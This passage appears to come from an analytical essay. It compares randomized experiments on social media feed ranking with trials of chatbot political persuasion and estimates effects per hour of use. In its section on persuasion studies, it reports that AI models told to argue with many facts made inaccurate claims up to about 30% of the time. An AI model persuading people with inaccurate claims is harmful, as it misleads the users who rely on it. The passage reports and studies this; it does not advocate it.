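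A randomized experiment avoids this problem. A lottery decides who gets which feed, so angry and calm people end up in both groups in similar numbers, and any later difference between the groups must come from the feed or from chance. The search-engine experiment swapped results at random for the same reason.

The meaning of a feed experiment's result depends on what the researchers hold constant. Some researchers replace the ranked feed with a chronological one. Users keep the app, their friends and the accounts they follow, but the order of posts, the mix of subjects and the time they spend can all change together. Other researchers keep the ranking and change one part of it, such as how often it shows hostile posts. Others pay people to leave the app, which removes the ranking along with friends' news, the ads and the habit of checking.

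Person-hours measure exposure to the whole app, and only the last design removes all of that exposure. But a company that adjusts its algorithm leaves the app in place, so ranking experiments come closer to measuring performative power.

### What ranking adds to a feed

A ranking can change opinions only if it first changes what people see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured how ranking changed what 806 Twitter users would see in February 2023. A browser extension collected the ten tweets the ranking would have put at the top of each user's feed. The researchers added the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, and the user rated all of them in random order. The study compared two feeds for the same person but did not change the feed anyone used, so it was an audit rather than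 a trial.

The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the newest ones, and 0.24 more hostility towards political opponents. (A standard deviation is the typical distance of a rating from the average, and is used here to compare ratings on different scales.) Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the opposing party, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08.

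When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, and they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. More time on a service is therefore weak evidence that people value what it shows them.

Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each user's 20 or so tweets by what the user said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all the improvement came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to the user's own side, while hostility towards the opponents stayed about the same. This gives some support to Rohin Shah's worry about what people would do with more control over their feeds. The pool of tweets was small, though, and the engagement ranking had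 picked half of it.

A later audit found a similar mismatch on X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, asked 715 American users about their values in autumn 2024 and compared the answers with the values that posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30, 95% interval 0.28 to 0.32), while posts that the ranking favoured tended to conflict with those values (correlation −0.15, interval −0.17 to −0.13). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

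Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the reason. People often reply to posts that offend them, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The data fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it in an experiment yet.

### The 2020 election study

The best-known test of whether ranking changes opinions took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, randomly gave some consenting users a chronological feed and left others with the usual ranking. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. A news report, *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023), put the number of volunteers at around 40,000.

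People with the chronological feed spent about 21% less time on the apps than those who kept the ranked feed. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, the ranked group spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and the chronological group spent 37% more (1.37 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 0.79). The news report claimed that the chronological group spent half as much time as the ranked group, perhaps because 37 is about half of 73.

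The feeds themselves changed a good deal. On Facebook:

| Kind of content | Average share of feed | Change with the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | up 15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | down 43% |

The changes are relative. Untrustworthy content, for example, rose from about 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. People also saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. On Instagram, political content rose by 4.8% and untrustworthy content by 22.1%, while uncivil content didn't fall.

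These figures are shares of the feed, and the chronological group spent less time reading it. If they saw posts at the same rate per minute as before, they saw about a third more untrustworthy posts in total but about 9% fewer political ones, even though the political share of their feed was higher.

Guess and colleagues found that none of this had a significant effect on how far apart people were on policy, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarization), their political knowledge or other key attitudes.

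### The emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the study, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud around the election. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, which altered the ranked feed they used as their comparison.

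Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period when the changes could have had an effect. Guess and colleagues had found 68.8% more untrustworthy content in the chronological feed than in the ranked one, which means the ranked feed had 40.9% less. The emergency measures could account for a considerable part of that difference.

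If the measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the 91-day study and did not affect the chronological feed, the gap between the feeds would have been about 22% without them, instead of 40.9%. But only 51 of those days fell on or after election day. If the measures applied only on those 51 days, the gap would have been about 32% without them. Both estimates are rough because Bagchi and colleagues counted links to outlets that a ratings site considers unreliable, while Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with repeated reports against them.

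The criticism applies most strongly to the conclusion that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation. It affects the null results on attitudes less directly. Those results still show that three months without the ranking used during the study made little difference to attitudes. But that ranking may have been calmer than usual, so the results don't show that the usual one is harmless.

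Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat but reply that it doesn't cover a comparison feed that changed partway through. The critics seem right, because a reader of the caveat would have imagined another platform or year rather than a change during the experiment.

The journal *Science* published the criticism with an editorial on the importance of context, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The argument then widened to who controls such research. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two members of the 2020 team, objects that academics who rely on a platform's own data and classifications can't fully check them. The team's agreement with Meta gave the academics the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could reject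 a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. These terms protected the findings from censorship but didn't require Meta to leave its algorithm unchanged.

### Changing one kind of post

The chronological feed changed many things at once, and some of their effects may have cancelled each other out. For example, seeing less incivility might make people like their opponents more, but seeing more untrustworthy content might have the opposite effect. Experiments that change only one feature of the feed avoid some of this problem.

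In one of the 2020 team's experiments, about 23,000 Facebook users saw no reshared posts for three months (Princeton University, 2023). Political news in their feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. The participants knew less about the news afterward, presumably because reshares had brought them reliable stories too. Their polarization didn't change significantly.

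In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues reduced what people saw from politically like-minded sources. Attitudes again didn't measurably change, and neither did time on Facebook (−0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.050 to 0.004). In the project's newest paper, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) removed about 70% of the content from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. They found no measurable effect on beliefs or attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of that content beforehand. Average users had seen little to start with, so for most people the cut removed few posts.

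An experiment on X chose what to change in the feed differently and got a different result. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted the posts most likely to make people hate each other. A language model scored each political post on eight signs, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence, and the researchers treated a post with at least four as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start.

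Participants installed a browser extension that re-sorted their X feeds as they loaded, so the researchers didn't need the company's cooperation. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in a test that reduced hostile posts and 529 were in a test that increased them. Each test had its own control group. The extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in the first test and raised it by 23% in the second.

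The day after the experiment, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Compared with the control groups:

- with fewer hostile posts, they were 2.11 degrees warmer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06)
- with more hostile posts, they were 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79)

Both intervals come close to zero, so the effects could be tiny or about twice as large as the estimates. Short questions inside the feed produced similar estimates, 3.24 degrees warmer (1.21 to 5.27) and 2.56 degrees colder (0.59 to 4.53). Anger while reading changed by about 5 points on a 100-point scale in each direction, but the survey afterwards found no significant change in emotions.

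Piccardi and colleagues compare the main effects to about three years of change in Americans' feelings towards the other party. This gives a sense of scale, but it doesn't show that a week of better ranking reverses three years of change, because they measured the effect after one day and don't know how long it lasts.

Curiously, adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them. The cut took hostile posts from 10.6% of the feed to about 1%, while the increase took them only to about 13%. If the effect were proportional to the number of posts added or removed, the cut should have done about four times as much as the increase. The intervals are wide enough to allow for that difference. The added posts may also have been stronger than usual, since the researchers took them from other participants' feeds.

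The participants identified as Democrats or Republicans, used X on a computer and had feeds with at least 5% political content, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. We would expect the largest effect in people like these. Most didn't notice any difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't adjusting their answers to please the researchers.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

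Piccardi and colleagues tested a ranking of their own design, while the newest randomized comparison, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), tested X's actual ranking. The researchers paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, again without the company's help. Their main sample was 4,965 people.

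Before the study, about three-quarters of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off. In each, the researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who kept the feed they had.

Turning it on had political effects among the 1,206 people who had started with the chronological feed:

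| Outcome after turning the algorithm on | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 4.7 points more | 0.7 to 8.7 |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 5.5 points more | 0.8 to 10.2 |
| Viewed Ukraine's president positively | 7.4 points less | 1.8 to 13.0 |
| Followed any conservative account | 3.7 points more | 0.5 to 7.0 |

The differences are in percentage points. With so many outcomes, a few would pass a significance test by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. That index moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). Partisanship and affective polarization didn't change detectably, and Democrats' views hardly changed.

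Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people who had started with it on, the same index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, and the published *P* value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. If turning the algorithm off had fully reversed the effect of turning it on, the index would have moved by about −0.12, well outside that interval.

The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear than in the chronological feed, and posts from news organizations 58% less likely. People who turned it on began following conservative activists they discovered, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on contained 9.0 percentage points more posts by conservative accounts (2.6 to 15.5) than those of people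 who never had. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use still follows the accounts it led her to, so it continues to affect what she sees.

This is an example of the baseline problem from the discussion of performative power. An investigator who only turned the algorithm off would have concluded that it had no effect on politics.

Other explanations are possible. People who had chosen a chronological feed themselves were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got similar results, but they couldn't adjust for personality. The experiment also couldn't measure how much the algorithm had already changed the three-quarters of participants who were using it when the study began. The political direction of the effect was measured only on X in 2023, and another company's ranking might favour the left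 or neither side.

### Leaving the app

Hunt Allcott and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the chronological-feed study, paid people to deactivate Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The comparison group deactivated for only the first week. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You Happier* (2025) gives the main samples as 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the app.

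People who left Facebook improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041. That is equivalent to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes", or about a fifth of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training. People spent much of the freed time on other apps, including other social apps, as in John List's experiment, so the study compares using Facebook with whatever people did instead.

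The benefit to mood seems to come from leaving the app rather than reordering posts. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction. When people turned X's algorithm off, an index of low wellbeing moved by 0.010 standard deviations, with an implied interval from about −0.03 to 0.05, so an improvement as large as the 0.060 from leaving Facebook is unlikely. But the two experiments used different apps and questions, and nobody has compared both changes on one app with the same survey.

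Leaving an app also cuts people off from useful information. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) describes a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. People who left Facebook felt better but knew less about politics. People in the 2020 study also knew less about the news when their feeds had no reshares, but a chronological feed didn't significantly change their political knowledge. People apparently learn from the news that others share, and the order of the feed matters little.

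Deactivating an account has sometimes changed people's politics where re-sorting their feed hasn't. Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow found that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In 2020, deactivating it lowered participants' self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Gauthier and colleagues point out that deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they have come to follow, while a chronological feed keeps showing posts from those accounts.

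### How far the results conflict

Newspaper readers could be forgiven for thinking that these experiments contradict each other. Science Media Centre Spain presented the conclusions of Piccardi and colleagues as contradicting the earlier work on Facebook and Instagram. But the experiments changed different things and asked different questions:

| What changed | Feelings towards the other party | Other political views |
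|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram ranking off, 3 months | No significant change | No significant change |
| Fewer hostile posts on X, 7 days | 2.11 degrees warmer | Not a main outcome |
| More hostile posts on X, 7 days | 2.48 degrees colder | Not a main outcome |
| X's ranking on, 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X's ranking off, 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change |

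The two experiments that turned off a company's ranking had consistent results. The political effects appeared when researchers turned a ranking on or changed hostile posts directly, and the Meta experiments did neither.

Participants in the hostile-posts experiment also saw a larger share of political posts, about a third compared with 13.5% on Facebook in 2020. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all of one type of harmful content, whereas Facebook's chronological feed reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy content.

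Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking adds hostile tweets, and Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts make people colder towards the other party. Turning on X's ranking should therefore have made people colder, but Gauthier and colleagues found no sign of this. The ranking may add too few hostile posts to matter, or people may get used to them within seven weeks. The measure may also have been too blunt, because it combined feelings about the parties with partisanship, which rarely changes in a summer. Running the ten-day experiment for several months would help to decide among these explanations.

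Time spent was a bad guide to a feed's influence in two cases. On Facebook and Instagram, people spent about a fifth less time and their attitudes stayed the same. In the hostile-posts experiment, people's feelings changed but their time on X didn't change significantly.

### What trials of individuals miss

All of these trials changed the feeds of only a small number of people, so they don't measure how ranking affects what people make, such as misleading thumbnails on YouTube. Suppose a comedian has a million followers on X and 200 of them are in a trial that hides angry posts. She has no reason to change her act. If X hid angry posts from everyone, she and every other comedian who relies on outrage might lose half their audience and write different jokes, and the trial would not detect that change.

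Ranking also influences the chronological feed used for comparison, because people posting on X have spent years learning what the ranking rewards. Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effect of ranking on anger and hostility may therefore be larger than the difference between the two feeds. It could also be smaller if people stop reacting to angry and hostile posts.

A feed change can also distort a trial's result by affecting the control group. Suppose a calmer feed makes each person who gets it 4 degrees warmer towards the other party. They complain less about politics at dinner, and their relatives in the control group become 1 degree warmer too. The trial would report a difference of 3 degrees instead of 4. This influence usually makes the two groups more alike, so the trial understates the effect.

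Quitting an app alone also differs from quitting it as a group. A student who deactivates Instagram while her classmates stay may miss invitations, which would offset some of the benefit. If the whole class quit, they would send invitations another way. Allcott and colleagues measured the effect of quitting alone, but a school or government considering a ban needs to know the effect of quitting as a group.

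The participants aren't typical users either. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook deactivation study, and about one in 530 ended up in the final sample. The rest ignored the invitation, didn't want to give up Facebook, or failed to qualify. People who agree to leave an app for money may be those who suspect it is bad for them. The participants in the chronological-feed study were much heavier users than average.

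The longest of these trials lasted only three months, while people have used ranked feeds for more than a decade. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who organized the 2020 study, said they didn't know why attitudes hadn't changed. Three months may have been too short, the platforms may already have had their effect, or people may have had too many other sources of information.

Researchers could deal with some of these problems by randomizing whole schools or towns, so that friends get the same feed. This still wouldn't change what creators make, because their audiences are spread over many towns. To do that, a platform has to change its ranking for nearly everyone, as YouTube did when it switched to watch time. But when everyone gets the new ranking on the same day, there is no control group.

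## Experiments on what conversations change, hour for hour

Chatbots are easier to test than feeds. Researchers can put a language model in an online survey, tell it what to argue and randomly choose who talks to it, without help from a platform. They also know how long each conversation lasted, which helps when comparing effects per hour.

### One conversation about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated how far they agreed with a political statement, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again on the same 100-point scale. The researchers told each model which side to argue. Participants could stop after two exchanges without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. Averaged across versions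 of the experiment, the conversations moved participants 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

Models persuaded best when the researchers told them to supply plenty of facts and evidence. That instruction produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The fact-heavy approach also reduced accuracy. About 30% of the claims in the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Between 36% and 42% of the shift that GPT-4o produced remained a month later.

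Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's conversations were 41% more persuasive than its messages, which implies that the message moved people about 7 points and the conversation about 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Reading 200 words takes about 50 seconds, so even if the 41% is right, people moved about 7 points in under a minute and only about 3 more in a conversation that took ten times as long.

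Opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change than opinions on policies. Before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved roughly 10 points towards the candidate they had favoured less.

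*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the study, reports that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai conclude that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale" from political advertising, which they estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. That comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because someone can move 3 points on a scale of support without changing her vote. Science News reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote.

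### Chatbots against expert persuaders

A newer set of experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

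The policy conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. In the first two experiments, AI moved people 13.9 points compared with a control group who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The debaters moved them 8.3 points, or 9.7 after coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader in those experiments reliably beat the AI.

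The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write at human speed. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. When it had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply and keep to roughly 55 words, it did no better than the coached debaters. The slowed conversations had as many exchanges as the others, and the waiting alone took about ten minutes, so the AI had no less of people's time. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. An hour of conversation can therefore have very different effects depending on how much the AI says in it.

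In a separate test, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence relative to the control group, and a conversation with a canvasser from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about their political views, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of AI or canvassers on a new donation. Any measurable effect so long after 14 minutes of text is still notable, but judging the technology by the immediate result would overestimate its lasting effect nearly sevenfold.

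### Four weeks with ChatGPT

People who use chatbots at home return day after day, and usually nobody has instructed the chatbot to change their minds. A four-week trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI came closer to this kind of use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

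Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, about two and a half hours over the four weeks. That is roughly ten times as long as one of the policy debates, but less than many people spend on a feed in a week. Because the average is so close to the required five minutes, we can infer little from it about how long people would have talked by choice.

With daily time held constant, people who used the chatbot's neutral or expressive voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than people who used text. On the 1-to-4 loneliness scale, the regression coefficients were −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the expressive one. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot for longer. People assigned to personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own (0.03), but less dependent on the chatbot.

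Adjusting for time creates a problem because the version people received affected how long they talked. Those with the expressive voice averaged 6.16 minutes a day, and those with text averaged 4.35. Comparing people who talked for equally long therefore no longer compares the randomly assigned groups, which could explain some of the small differences.

The result that got the most attention is that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the experiment didn't randomly assign how much time people spent with it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but heavy users may still have differed from light users in other ways that explain the result.

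On average, loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. But every group used a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial only compares kinds of chatbot use, so it can't show how much an hour with a chatbot changes loneliness. Its results therefore can't be compared with those of the experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram.

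### Getting people into the conversation

The persuasion trials differ from daily use in ways that mostly enlarge their effects. Researchers paid people to take part, so participants read arguments they might otherwise have skipped. They also instructed the models to persuade. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), a press release on the study by Lin and colleagues, reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. By contrast, most people open ChatGPT for practical advice, writing or information.

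People may also be more suspicious outside a survey. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested three-round conversations about economic misconceptions and found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. But persuasion in daily use may be harder to spot. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist who studies persuasion, gave Science News the example of someone who asks about dinner and is told that a dish is Kamala Harris's favourite.

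*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) argues that most studies focus on how much a message persuades each person and neglect how many people see it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both.

The first experiment, with 5,198 Americans, compared a short chatbot conversation about college fees for undocumented immigrants with a three-minute video of a teacher arguing the same case. Each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. In a second experiment, which used a newer model and covered three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

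Chen and colleagues then paid to recruit people for conversations outside the experiments and estimated the cost of each extra supporter:

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advertisement on Meta's apps | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
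| Chatbot, through the same apps with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that the advertisement would keep 1% of the effect they had measured in the survey, since viewers at home pay less attention, and that the chatbot would keep all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people they recruited through Meta seemed less willing to engage than survey participants.

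At the typing and reading speeds used earlier for ChatGPT messages, the median conversation in the first experiment would take about three and a half minutes. Twenty conversations, enough for one lasting convert at 5 points each, would take about 1.2 hours. To match that, an advertiser would need 2,000 views (17 to 33 hours of viewing) under the 1% assumption, or 143 views (1.2 to 2.4 hours) under the 14% assumption. An hour with the chatbot therefore has the same effect as between one and 28 hours of advertisements, depending mainly on a number that the experts guessed.

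Recruitment was the harder problem. The advertisement offering a dollar reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. An advertiser on YouTube, by contrast, can show a message to people who came to watch something else.

### The break-even

The total change a technology causes is its hours multiplied by its average effect per hour. If people spend 15 times as many hours on feeds as on chatbots, the average chatbot hour must shift a given outcome 15 times as much as the average feed hour for the totals to match. For phone apps alone, the ratio is 52 to 1, so the chatbot hour would need 52 times the effect.

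The average chatbot hour includes time people spend on cover letters and spreadsheet formulas. If only one chatbot hour in ten affects an outcome such as people's political views, and people spend 15 hours on feeds for every hour with chatbots, each of those relevant hours would need 150 times the effect of an average feed hour for chatbots to match feeds. The feed average already accounts for irrelevant content such as cooking videos, because feed trials measure the effect of everything people saw.

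The closest match between a feed trial and a chatbot trial is probably in feelings towards the other political side. When Piccardi and colleagues hid most hostile posts on X for a week, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, people moved about 3 points towards the opposing candidate in six minutes with a chatbot. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

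Six minutes is a tenth of an hour, so the chatbot's effect works out at 30 points an hour. For the feed, the answer depends on how long participants spent on X. If they spent half an hour a day, the week's exposure was 3.5 hours and the effect was 0.6 points an hour, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's. Only part of real chatbot time would resemble the experiment, so the last two columns below show how large that part would have to be for chatbots to match feeds:

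| Assumed time on X | Feed effect per hour | Chatbot effect relative to feed | Share needed at 15 to 1 | Share needed at 52 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day | 1.2 points | 25 times | 60% | more than all |
| 30 minutes a day | 0.6 points | 50 times | 30% | more than all |
| 60 minutes a day | 0.3 points | 100 times | 15% | 52% |

On the table's figures, feeds have more influence, but the calculation is too fragile to settle the question. Nobody has suggested that 15% of chatbot time goes to political persuasion, let alone 60%.

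### Why the calculation is fragile

The 95% interval for the feed experiment's effect ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Assuming half an hour a day on X, that uncertainty alone means the chatbot's effect per hour could be anywhere from 26 to 700 times the feed's. X's own ranking had no detectable effect on feelings towards the other party, so comparing the chatbot with it could give almost any ratio, because it means dividing by an effect close to zero.

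One scale measures warmth towards a party and the other measures support for one politician over another, so the outcomes are less alike than they look. Comparing policy opinions gives a very different answer. Turning on X's ranking for seven weeks moved an index of political opinions by 0.12 standard deviations. The British chatbot trials moved opinions by 9.4 points in nine minutes, or 0.31 standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points. If users spent half an hour a day on X, the chatbot's effect per hour was more than 400 times the feed's.

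But the chatbot argued about one issue at a time, while the index combined several. A conversation about rent control probably leaves people's views on Ukraine unchanged. If the index gave equal weight to ten unrelated issues, a conversation about one of them would move the index a tenth as far as it moved views on that issue, and the ratio would fall from over 400 to about 43. The ratio from the same two experiments is therefore either well above the 52-to-1 threshold or somewhat below it, depending on how broadly we define the outcome.

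Dividing by hours also assumes that every minute has the same effect. At 13.9 points in 14 minutes, an hour of conversation would move someone about 60 points, which would take a person who started at 50 past the end of the scale. The comparison with 200-word messages suggests that most of the effect of a chatbot's argument comes in the first minute or so. Short exposures therefore look more powerful per hour than long ones, whatever the technology. This favours chatbots in every comparison above, because the chatbot experiments lasted minutes and the feed experiments lasted days or weeks.

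Decay also works differently for feeds and chatbots. A month after the American conversations, only about a point of the shift remained, which cuts the middle row's 50 times to about 17. The hostile-posts experiment has no one-month figure for comparison. However, a feed user is exposed again the next day, while a participant in a chatbot trial had only one conversation. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, note that researchers and pundits generally accept that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and accumulate over many. If both are true of chatbots, a daily user's views could shift more than any of these trials suggest.

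The trials also make different comparisons. Chatbot trials compare an argument with no argument, while feed trials compare two feeds that both contain plenty of politics. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a video that a feed could easily show moved people as far in three minutes as the chatbot did in about the same time. The large difference per hour between feeds and chatbots may therefore be due less to the technologies than to researchers filling the chatbot's minutes, but not most of the feed's, with persuasion.

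Individual shifts can cancel or add up with chatbots, as they can with feeds. Suppose two rival campaigns each use a chatbot to move 500 people 3 points their way. The shifts total 3,000 points, but the net change between the candidates is zero. An assistant that moved 1,000 people a tenth of a point in the same direction would cause a net change of 100 points, though no trial of ordinary size would detect a shift that small. Hostile posts in a feed can make both sides colder toward each other, so their effects on polarization add up even when their effects on an election cancel.

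### Whether a few intense hours could matter more

Persuasive conversations can reach a lot of people without taking up many hours in total. If one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users spent 14 minutes arguing about politics with it in a given week, those 12 million conversations would take 2.8 million hours. That is less than a thousandth of the time people spend on generative AI in a week, and would hardly show up in any panel. But if the model argued consistently for one side, and had even a fraction of its effect in the experiments, the conversations could matter in a close election.

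However, the experiments give little reason to think that such conversations are common. ChatGPT users mostly don't ask for a debate, and the company would have to give the model a side to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues describe sustained conversations like theirs as hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that digital content varies far more in how much exposure it gets than in how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more. On politics, it is therefore more likely that the large effects found in trials rarely occur in ordinary use than that a few intense hours outweigh all the time people spend on feeds.

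The balance may be different for purchases, health and money, because users start those conversations themselves and no campaign has to pay $3.68 to start one. Someone who asks an assistant what to buy already wants an answer and may act on it the same day.
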